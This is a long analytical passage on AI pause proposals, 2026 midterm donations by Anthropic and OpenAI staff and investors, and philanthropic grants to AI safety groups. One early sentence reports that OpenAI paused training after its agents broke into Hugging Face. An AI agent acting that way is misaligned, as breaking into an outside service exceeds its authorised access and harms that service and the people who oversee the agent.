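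The argument against one company pausing alone is strongest when competitors are close behind and the pause is long. Karnofsky thinks some competitors would treat Anthropic's absence as an opportunity, and that without clear proof of danger a pause would look like a false alarm. Short interruptions seem easier to survive. The government kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for 18 days in June 2026, though the company's researchers could presumably keep working during that time. Five months later, Anthropic raised a record sum from investors. Altman said OpenAI had to pause its model training in July after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither case is strong evidence about a pause lasting years.

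### What lab leaders now support

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and Axios describes it as the first leading lab to do so explicitly. In his September essay, Amodei went further and argued that labs must slow down. He proposed that labs take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so.

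His plan has three steps. First, each lab would give evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

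Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision may have hurt OpenAI's shareholders, who must wait longer for an easy way to sell, but the company can still list its shares later.

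Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". By his account, this slowdown wouldn't weaken Anthropic against its competitors, so his support for it is only modest evidence that he would accept a rule that did.

He also admits that he has changed his mind. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Self-interest may explain the change, since Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and ahead of it in 2026. But Altman and Musk also endorsed the slowdown, and they would gain much less from preserving Anthropic's lead.

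Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid rules it didn't choose. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or a trick to influence the midterm elections.

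According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles for legislation that Amodei was proposing by November include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. A speed limit would probably most restrict the labs closest to automating their research, including Anthropic, so it could set the company back more than a freeze that kept every lab in place. In early December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about how to measure this and when to slow down.

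### Does competition with China rule out a pause?

The most common objection to a US slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei accepts a version of this objection. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because a longer delay would let projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. If China is six to nine months behind, as US senators have estimated, a six-month pause by US labs would use up most or all of the lead. Tighter chip controls could allow a longer pause if they widened the lead as much as Anthropic predicts.

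The objection may overstate how much a US pause would help China. Amodei believes that Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, and during a pause they would have no new US models to copy. If this slowed them by a third, they would gain only four months on US labs during a six-month pause. US labs could also use the pause to improve their defences against theft.

Many people outside the labs make the same objection. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if US labs slowed down, and the Trump administration has argued that international rules on AI would hold the US back against China. People outside the labs may own shares in them, and Sacks, who also makes the argument, is a technology investor. But lab shares are unlikely to explain the whole government's position. A shareholder who raises the objection therefore gives only weak evidence of self-interest, even though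 the objection protects the shares.

The objection is also much stronger against a long US-only pause than against an international one. If China paused too, the main difficulty would be checking that it had done so, which is why some experts told Nolan they favour something like a nuclear arms control treaty, with verification and limits on both sides. The objection is weakest against what the 1,324 employees requested, because developing ways to verify a slowdown doesn't require any US lab to slow down first.

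## Political donations by lab staff, founders and investors

Unlike signing an open letter, making a political donation costs money, and US law puts most large donations on the public record. In the 2026 midterm elections, dozens of employees at Anthropic and OpenAI gave to politicians who had written laws to regulate those companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave about 40 times as much to the opposing side as other OpenAI staff gave to these politicians and their allies.

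### The two networks

Two networks of super PACs dominated election spending on AI. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one super PAC that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

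| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest named backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25m each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25m together | Anthropic, $40m that may not pay for electioneering; Dario Amodei, $1m |
| Reported income | $75.8m to its main super PAC by 30 June 2026 | More than $80m, by its own account, before Anthropic's second gift |
| Democratic super PAC | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
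| Republican super PAC | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The figures for Leading the Future's donors come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network itself claimed a larger total, more than $140 million raised by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but that sum covers its affiliates and may include pledges.

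*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Andreessen and Horowitz's venture capital firm among OpenAI's investors. The firm also has stakes in many other technology companies, so its founders probably have less reason than Brockman to favour one lab over another.

Public First's income is harder to trace because its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) and can keep its donors' names private. Public First Action says it has raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*).

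### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The group may not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office, according to Anthropic (2026).

Few outsiders knew about this restriction at first. Newspapers assumed that the February gift would pay for campaign advertisements until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the restriction in April. Anthropic disclosed it only after Transformer asked whether the gift broke the law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer thought the confusion had probably helped Public First by making the group look like a match for Leading the Future.

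Anthropic's money can still help candidates indirectly despite the restriction. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must spend less than half of its money on electoral politics. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Educational ads can also mention politicians. One of the group's ads said that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked voters to call him about AI safeguards.

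In February, Anthropic listed four priorities for the money: transparency, a federal framework that would not weaken state laws, rules on biological and cyber risks, and chip export controls. The first three would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. Anthropic argued that the policies would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". In July, it also called for civil penalties to enforce safe practices and for government power to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Neither announcement asked for new rights for victims to sue or for a general pause in AI development. The $40 million is the company's money, so it is weak evidence of what employees and investors would fund themselves.

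### What Anthropic's founders and staff gave

Transformer runs a tracker that sorts Federal Election Commission (FEC) records by the employer each donor named. By October 2026 it showed that Anthropic staff had given $5.29 million to the AI-related committees and candidates it follows.

| Recipient | Amount | Number of gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's three super PACs | $3.36m | 9 |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores | $790,000 | 6 |
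| AnthroPAC, Anthropic's staff-funded committee | $360,074 | 384 |
| Alex Bores, New York | $263,000 | 80 |
| Scott Wiener, California | $202,199 | 69 |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | $191,863 | 68 |
| Four other candidates | $123,100 | 38 |

Bores sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. Anthropic employees were therefore giving to legislators whose bills would bind their own company, and to a network that wanted more such laws.

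Amodei and five colleagues gave all but $5,000 of the $4.15 million that went to super PACs. One of the five, the researcher Daniel Ziegler, gave the entire $790,000 that went to Dream NYC. The filings list his name in two orders, so a count of unique names would include him twice.

Press reports disagree about how much Anthropic staff other than Amodei gave to the super PAC called Public First. The filings show five gifts:

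- Peter Lofgren, $999,900
- Shauna Kravec, $500,000
- Jan Leike, $400,000
- Nicholas Joseph, $250,000
- Adam Jermyn, $5,000.

These five gifts add up to $2,154,900. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* puts the total at more than $2 million, and other outlets round it up to $2.2 million. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of the coverage, gives $2,149,900 because it covers only the 40 largest gifts from Anthropic staff, which leaves out Jermyn's. It also cites a figure of $1.26 million from a story based on Bloomberg's reporting. No combination of the five gifts adds up to that, so the figure may be a mistake or may include something else. Some totals differ because they include the $205,000 that Leike and Lofgren gave to Public First's two partisan super PACs.

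Anthropic employees fund AnthroPAC, but the company's committee chooses which candidates receive the money. At least three co-founders gave to it, including Jack Clark, who gave $5,000.

Tom Brown, another co-founder, gave to Republicans. His largest gift was $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). He also gave $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Transformer's total for Anthropic staff leaves out both gifts because its tracker doesn't follow the Senate Leadership Fund and the FEC doesn't record gifts to candidates for governor.

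Brown's few earlier gifts went to Democrats and to Senator Bernie Sanders, who received $35 in 2016. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, writes that Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, when Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that the couple wanted to build relationships in Washington.

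Shultz is openly hostile to the couple, but the timing suggests that they wanted access to people in power. Such gifts could protect Anthropic's value without supporting any particular rule, so a study that sorted donations only by the policies they promote would miss them. The gift to Blackburn is a partial exception, because in March she had published a draft bill that would make AI developers liable for harm. Brown may have liked that draft, or may only have wanted an ally in the party that held the White House.

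### OpenAI's staff and their president

OpenAI is a better test case than Anthropic because its staff and its president supported opposite sides. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, compared the two companies using FEC filings from January 2025 to June 2026.

| Recipient | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people |
| Scott Wiener | $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people |
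| Dream NYC | $790,000 from one person | $200,000 from one person |
| Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for stricter rules | None listed | $205,000 from two people |
| Leading the Future | None listed | $12.5m from Brockman, and as much from his wife |

Guardrails Alliance was set up partly to counter Leading the Future. WIRED later identified more OpenAI donors to the group. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reports that seven current employees gave it more than $215,000 in total. She also reports that OpenAI staff gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and Rutinel. Together with the gift to Dream NYC, these donations total about $635,000.

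Two thirds of this came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. He gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC and another $28,000 to the three candidates. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

Brockman's side spent far more, including more than $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores alone. Mission Local counts $50 million in political donations from the Brockmans, divided between Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump.

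OpenAI says that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that Brockman and other employees donate in a personal capacity. But Leading the Future's positions have changed along with the company's. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes how the network and its advocacy group, Build American AI, spent $10 million in 2025 on a campaign for a federal law to override state AI laws. In 2026 Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. This could mean that OpenAI influenced the network, or that both responded to the same political trend.

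Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that software matches donors to labs by the employer named in the filing, and sometimes the filing is wrong. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found $17,500 of gifts listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. In Transformer's June table of OpenAI donors, $7,000 of the $50,000 given to Bores is listed under a name that also appears on the Anthropic list.

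The filings also omit people whose gifts to a recipient total $200 or less, and they don't record whether a donor owns shares. Most employees of these labs probably own shares, but former employees and investors with large holdings would appear under another employer.

### How much the gifts reveal about self-interest

The OpenAI gifts are good evidence that some people with shares in a lab will pay to support rules on their own firm. Bores's original bill could have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model and exposed it to fines of up to $30 million. OpenAI had also opposed Wiener's SB 1047. The donors had nothing obvious to gain financially, and they publicly opposed one of the most powerful people at their company.

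However, their gifts hardly put their shares at risk. Suppose an employee with $10 million of OpenAI shares gives $200,000 to help elect Bores. The gift raises his chance of winning by one percentage point, and his presence in Congress raises the chance of a strict law by five points. If that law would cut the share price by 2%, then

expected loss on the shares = $10 million × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = $100

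The employee donates $200,000 but gives up only $100 in expected share value. The donation shows that the employee cares a lot about AI policy, but it is a poor test of whether they would accept a large loss on their shares.

The same invented figures give an expected loss of $200,000 for someone with $20 billion of shares. A founder that rich could justify spending about that much to defeat Bores on financial grounds alone, while an ordinary employee could not. If self-interest affects political giving, it should be easiest to see among the largest shareholders. Brockman's giving fits this prediction, but Amodei's does not, since he gave $1 million to the network that wanted stricter rules. His gift was small for someone with his wealth, though, and he believes the policies it supported would leave Anthropic's competitive position intact.

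Few employees gave. Based on the LinkedIn staff counts from July 2026, about one in 650 OpenAI employees (16 people) and one in 120 Anthropic employees (45 people) donated to Bores. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that these donors are a subset of workers who have strong political opinions, money to give and presumably job security. Many of the largest donors at OpenAI work on safety, so they may have held these views before they received any shares. Employees who feared regulation could also leave the political spending to Brockman.

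OpenAI's donors may also have personal ties to Anthropic. The two companies recruit from the same small community of AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where effective altruism is influential, and people move between the two. Writers on online forums popular in that community urged readers to support Bores and Wiener. An OpenAI researcher might therefore share the politics of friends at Anthropic, or hope to work there one day. Such ties would help explain why the two groups gave to the same people, but they wouldn't reduce the cost of the rules to OpenAI.

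Anthropic employees' gifts are less informative because their chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to the same side. Employees may sincerely agree with him, want his approval, or expect the policies to help the company. People with no known stake in a lab gave for similar reasons. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley, gave $500,000 to Public First's super PACs to counteract the AI industry's political spending, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

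Staff at Google DeepMind gave at least $320,000 to federal races. One engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000 of that to Public First. Because Google has other businesses, her gift is weaker evidence of financial sacrifice than a similar gift from someone at OpenAI would be.

Brockman's support for Leading the Future fits half of the critics' claim, because he funded opposition to rules that would bind his own lab. It is not evidence that he favours rules that bind competitors, because the network mainly sought lighter regulation under one national law, which would benefit Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. Technology founders also tend to be sceptical of business regulation in general, so Brockman may believe what the network argues.

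### What the advertisements promoted

Public First began advertising in February 2026. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reports that the first advertisements praised two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Pete Ricketts for his support of chip export controls. Neither export controls nor child safety laws would cost Anthropic much. The child safety laws would probably cost social media companies such as Meta more than Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses.

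Most advertisements from the two networks can't be sorted by the kind of rule they promoted. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs supported at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, with advertisements that did not mention AI. Fortune (2026) reported that advertisements and flyers in Illinois only occasionally alluded to the industries that had paid for them. The Tech Oversight Project collects advertisements from ten groups in *Elections 2026* (2026) but warns that it can't catalogue everything they run online.

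The few messages that journalists described in detail divide as follows.

| Advertisement | Group | Message | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Public First Action | Children's online safety | Mostly binds social media companies |
| Pete Ricketts | Defending Our Values | Chip export controls | Binds Anthropic's Chinese competitors |
| Josh Gottheimer | Public First Action | AI safeguards | Not specified |
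| Roger Marshall | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group | Left-wing politicians would regulate AI for their own benefit | Against regulation |

One of the four messages promoted a rule that binds Anthropic's competitors, and none promoted liability or a pause. Four messages are far too few to establish a pattern. Campaigns also choose topics that appeal to local voters and make the candidate look good. Export controls were a natural topic for a Republican senator who already supported them, whatever the donors cared about most.

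The amounts spent on each candidate are better evidence. Public First's network spent about $15 million to support Bores, who had sponsored a law that would bind US labs, and less than $300,000 to support Ricketts. That split is hard to explain if the network mainly wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. However, the spending on Bores may partly have been a response to Leading the Future, which had targeted him as a warning to other politicians.

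### How the candidates fared

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Sledge calculates that by late October, 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

Bores lost his primary in June to Micah Lasher. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation. Leading the Future had defeated its target, but the winner was no less in favour of regulation. Public First had backed Bores and outspent Leading the Future.

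One or both networks also had disappointing results in several later races. The figures below come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| General election race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8m for Darline Graham, with another pro-AI group | None listed | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,428 for Aaron Flint | None listed | Flint conceded |
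| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in her primary | None listed | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th district | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,426 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
| Colorado, 8th district | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| Alabama, 2nd district | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in his primary | Marques lost |

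In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance, which OpenAI employees helped to fund, spent $612,000 against Buckhout. That was more than Leading the Future, the OpenAI president's network, had spent to help her win her primary. Buckhout lost the election, but it was a good year for Democrats and she might have lost without that spending.

Win rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries by July. But White describes a common strategy of giving fairly small sums to near-certain winners, which earns their goodwill and makes a super PAC look powerful. A donor could also gain even when its candidates lost, if other politicians became afraid to propose strict laws. That effect would be valuable to a lab's shareholders but very hard to measure. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was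 clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent.

### Donors the public can't identify

The largest gap in this evidence is the money that passed through Public First Action. By April 2026 the group had sent at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. None of that money could have come from Anthropic's restricted gift, so it must have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name. Leading the Future's main super PAC named all of its donors, but its advocacy group, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its own.

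Undisclosed donations could easily exceed the known ones. When Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, Anthropic had given $20 million of it. The remaining $60 million or more is about 19 times what Anthropic staff are known to have given to the super PAC Public First. If Anthropic shareholders provided most of that money, they have spent far more on AI politics than appears in FEC records, but if it came from philanthropists with no lab shares, Public First depends much less on Anthropic's wealth than critics assume.

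Donors can also choose whether their gifts become public. An employee who wants to be seen supporting regulation can give to a super PAC, which must disclose its donors, while one who doesn't want to annoy an employer can give to a 501(c)(4), which generally doesn't have to. The named donors may therefore be more willing than other donors to take a public position.

Donations to state politicians are public but scattered across state databases. In *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, Beale (2026) found donations that don't appear in FEC records. The employees gave while the state's legislators were considering new AI safety rules. States have passed most of the US laws that bind AI labs so far, so counting only federal donations could miss some of those most relevant to the critics' claim.

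## Charitable grants from people with lab shares

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, has helped fund campaigns to pause AI development, and his grants are unusually well documented. Anthropic's staff will eventually give far more money to charity, but most of their gifts have not been made yet or cannot be publicly traced to the donor.

### What Tallinn has funded

Tallinn gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes the grants it recommends to him. In each round, a panel of advisers estimates how much good each applicant would do with extra money. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each adviser and can adjust the final amounts. The process favours groups that at least one adviser is excited about, even if the others are not.

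In the second half of 2023, he supported three projects whose names indicate that they wanted a pause, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). The "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement", presumably run by Holly Elmore, was listed for $88,900, another moratorium project for $30,000 and PauseAI for $20,000. A project on AI safety litigation was listed for $404,200, nearly three times the total for the other three.

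PauseAI does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) or *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Both list larger sums for other groups that want to restrain the labs or make the case for doing so. The table also includes grants Tallinn made outside the main round in 2024, from the fund's *Initiative Committee*.

| Recipient | Relevant work | 2023, second half | 2024 | 2025 |
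|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three moratorium projects | Campaigns for a pause | $138,900 | None listed | None listed |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Argues for an international halt | None listed | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbies for safety laws | $600,000 | $2,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode and the Secure AI Project | Sponsored California's SB 53 | None listed | $50,000 | $1,036,000 |
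| AI Policy Institute | Polls the public about AI rules | None listed | $442,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour | $565,627 | $586,000 | $1,133,000 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Legal work on safety | None listed | $278,000 | $150,000 |

The 2025 column totals about $6.3 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculates that 86% of that year's money went to AI, so these groups were due about a fifth of the AI money. Some of their funding depended on other donors. MIRI was guaranteed only $215,000 and had to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere by the end of 2025 to receive the rest of its grant.

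Tallinn's choice of advisers also suggests that he does not want to protect Anthropic, in which he holds shares, from a pause. In 2025 his advisers included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who both lead MIRI and are two of the best-known advocates of a halt. Nearly all of MIRI's award, however, came from a separate panel on which neither of them sat.

He has probably also funded some work on rules that bind competitors. In 2024 he gave the Center for AI Safety $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls. But that year he also committed about $1.1 million to the Safe AI Forum and its International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. A donor who mainly wanted to hold back Chinese labs would have little reason to fund those dialogues.

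Other grants are harder to classify. Tallinn put at least $800,000 in 2024 into prototypes of "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices that would limit what an AI chip can be used for. A government could use them to enforce export controls on China, or all governments could use them to check that every lab was respecting an agreed slowdown.

### Counterexample or exception?

Tallinn, who holds shares in Anthropic, has funded work on rules that would bind his own firm. His published grant priorities have included liability laws, speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch, any of which could hurt Anthropic. One critic told him that most of the list was still too weak, because companies would find loopholes in complicated schemes. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update.

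He also kept criticising the industry after his shares became much more valuable. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026) appeared ten days after the shares began trading. A week later Tallinn told the BBC that AI training should pause, saying "That process needs to stop" (Dina, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, 2026).

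But Tallinn differs from most Anthropic shareholders, so he is a poor guide to how they will give. He was funding AI safety before the company existed, so his views came before his shares. He doesn't work there, so he has no boss or colleagues at the company to offend. He also had other wealth. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* (Tallinn, 2025), he explains that he had promised to give at least $42 million that year, based on the price of the cryptocurrency ether. He gave $51 million. The two lists for 2024 account for only about $36 million of that, so the published grants are not his whole record.

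Tallinn says his general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic's founders would have raised the money without him, and that the world needs his philanthropy most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments should do best. Like the founders who have pledged their shares, he therefore has an unselfish reason to want AI companies to be valuable. He accepts that it is fair to criticise someone who fears AI for investing in it. Wei Dai, another early writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly because he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

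### Moskovitz and Coefficient Giving

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna no longer profit personally from their Anthropic stake, which went to an unnamed nonprofit, but whoever runs that nonprofit may now have a reason to want a high share price. Their grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, is much larger than Tallinn's operation. In May 2026 it expected to give about $1 billion that year across all its causes, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box.

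Transformer reported Elmore's charge that Coefficient refuses to fund her group because Coefficient wants to serve Anthropic's interests. Transformer also printed a statement from Coefficient, but it was about raising money from other donors and did not address the charge.

Some facts make the charge plausible. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he had influenced Coefficient's grants since then, but also no mechanism that would prevent him from doing so.

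Coefficient's hopes for new clients may matter more than either Karnofsky or the old stake. It now advises other wealthy donors and invites people who want to give over $250,000 a year to join its funds. Newly rich Anthropic employees are obvious candidates. If Coefficient paid for pause campaigns with Moskovitz's money, an employee who gave to its AI safety fund might feel that their gift had freed up money for those campaigns. A grantmaker could avoid this problem by quietly leaving pause groups out, without any client having to ask.

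Other evidence counts against Elmore's explanation. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* dates from around 2020, before Moskovitz had any Anthropic shares. It describes support for scholarships, career advice and research groups such as GovAI. It also describes grants to the Wilson Center and to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to improve advice to governments on matters such as technological competition between great powers. The funder therefore already preferred research and training to public campaigns and was interested in rivalry with China.

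Tallinn and Moskovitz both held Anthropic shares in 2023, yet Tallinn apparently funded Elmore's project that year. Owning shares can't by itself explain why Tallinn supported her and Moskovitz didn't.

Coefficient also turns away groups that pose no obvious threat to Anthropic. It declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, which built tools for safety researchers. Coordinal's founder complained that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient acknowledges that it provides too much of the field's money and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". When a field depends this heavily on one funder, that funder's ordinary doubts about a group can do as much damage as a conflict of interest would.

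### What Anthropic's staff have given

Much less is known about Anthropic employees' charitable gifts. Three of them, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell, have publicly promised at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Neither this promise nor the separate founders' pledge specifies recipients.

Most of the money is unspent. Pledged staff shares and the company's match were worth about $76 billion after the listing, and Tallinn's 2024 grants totalled less than 0.1% of that. Some employees sold shares in February 2026 and may have been making grants since. Because donor-advised funds can hide who funded a grant, nobody outside the funds can tell how much staff have already given to AI policy, or whether pause groups received any of it.

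Transformer expects lab employees to use advisers close to effective altruism, such as Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. If a few advisers handle most of the gifts, thousands of employees could end up making much the same grants and leaving the same gaps.

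Much of that portfolio may be unrelated to AI. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that effective altruists often follow, recommends malaria medicines and bed nets. David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. A small sum for pause groups in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of donors' preferences unless spending on other AI policy had grown quickly.

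### The forum argument about grantees

The most detailed version of the worry about charities is a comment on an effective altruism forum. The commenter expects donors from the AI industry to choose charities whose aims suit their own interests and opinions. Even without threats, charities that hope for such money would then avoid annoying the donors, and writers and grantmakers might stop discussing pauses in AI development for the same reason.

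Transformer applied the comment's line about not biting "the hand that feeds them" to the donors. In the comment, it introduces a sentence about organisations that depend on donations, so it is mainly a prediction about grantees. The difference matters because grantees could censor themselves even if every donor were happy to fund criticism.

Another forum user predicted that people who expect Anthropic money might criticise Anthropic gently and OpenAI harshly, or adjust their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. This prediction comes closest to the claim that lab money increases support for rules that bind competitors, and the bias could arise even if no donor made a grant for that purpose.

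Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The tax filing gives no reason for the fall, which may simply reflect the timing of large grants. Even so, seeing those figures could make a charity director wary of offending a major donor and losing their funding.

Several grantees have nevertheless criticised the companies behind their funders' wealth:

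- SaferAI, which rates labs on safety, has Tallinn as its main funder and an Anthropic researcher among its advisers. It has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, though Anthropic still ranks first.
- Zvi Mowshowitz received an unconditional gift of $200,000 from Tallinn in 2024. In 2026 he wrote that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its safety commitments.
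- Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against its own main funder, and revealed that Anthropic's gift to Public First Action could not pay for election campaigns.

These cases show that grantees are not all silent, but they can't show how many critical reports went unwritten. Most of them also involve Tallinn, who wants AI training to stop and may well be glad to see Anthropic criticised. An employee who believes in the company's strategy could be much less tolerant of criticism, which can be tested once charities start to depend on that employee's money.

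### Whose money recipients refuse

A charity can protect itself by refusing gifts from people it may need to criticise. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it usually applies tighter limits than these and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Few of the likely recipients have a rule this strict.

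| Recipient | Stated rule in March 2026 | Tallinn's grants, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from labs, their executives or close working contacts on risk decisions | $752,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | No money from leading labs or their employees | $1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large labs | $600,000 |
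| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | No published policy on gifts from lab employees | $5.8 million |

Tallinn's grants to METR and Tarbell don't break either group's rule as stated, because he is an investor, not an executive or employee. But at November's share price, an early investor can have more to lose from a damning report than most of the staff whose money Tarbell refuses. METR's rule as quoted would also allow a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer with $50 million of shares, unless one of its stricter limits applied.

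An employee can also give to a fund at Longview or Coefficient, which then makes a grant to a charity that would have refused the employee's cheque. This protects the charity somewhat, since it doesn't know whom to please, but less so if everyone knows that most of the fund's money comes from Anthropic.

The forum comment suggests several stronger measures. Charities could disclose how much of their income comes from people with large AI holdings, and cap that share. Those that work on sensitive policy questions could refuse major gifts from such people. Donors could also pay several years in advance, or let someone independent decide whether to renew a grant, so that a charity could publish an unwelcome finding without immediately risking its income.

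Labs can also put pressure on METR without funding it. METR deliberately found donors outside the usual AI safety circle, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, but it still needs labs to let it test models before release. When *Who Funds the Watchdogs* appeared in 2026, no law required labs to give this access, so a lab that disliked METR's findings could withdraw it.

Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but this may not rule out donations from its employees.

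### Other reasons pause and liability groups get little

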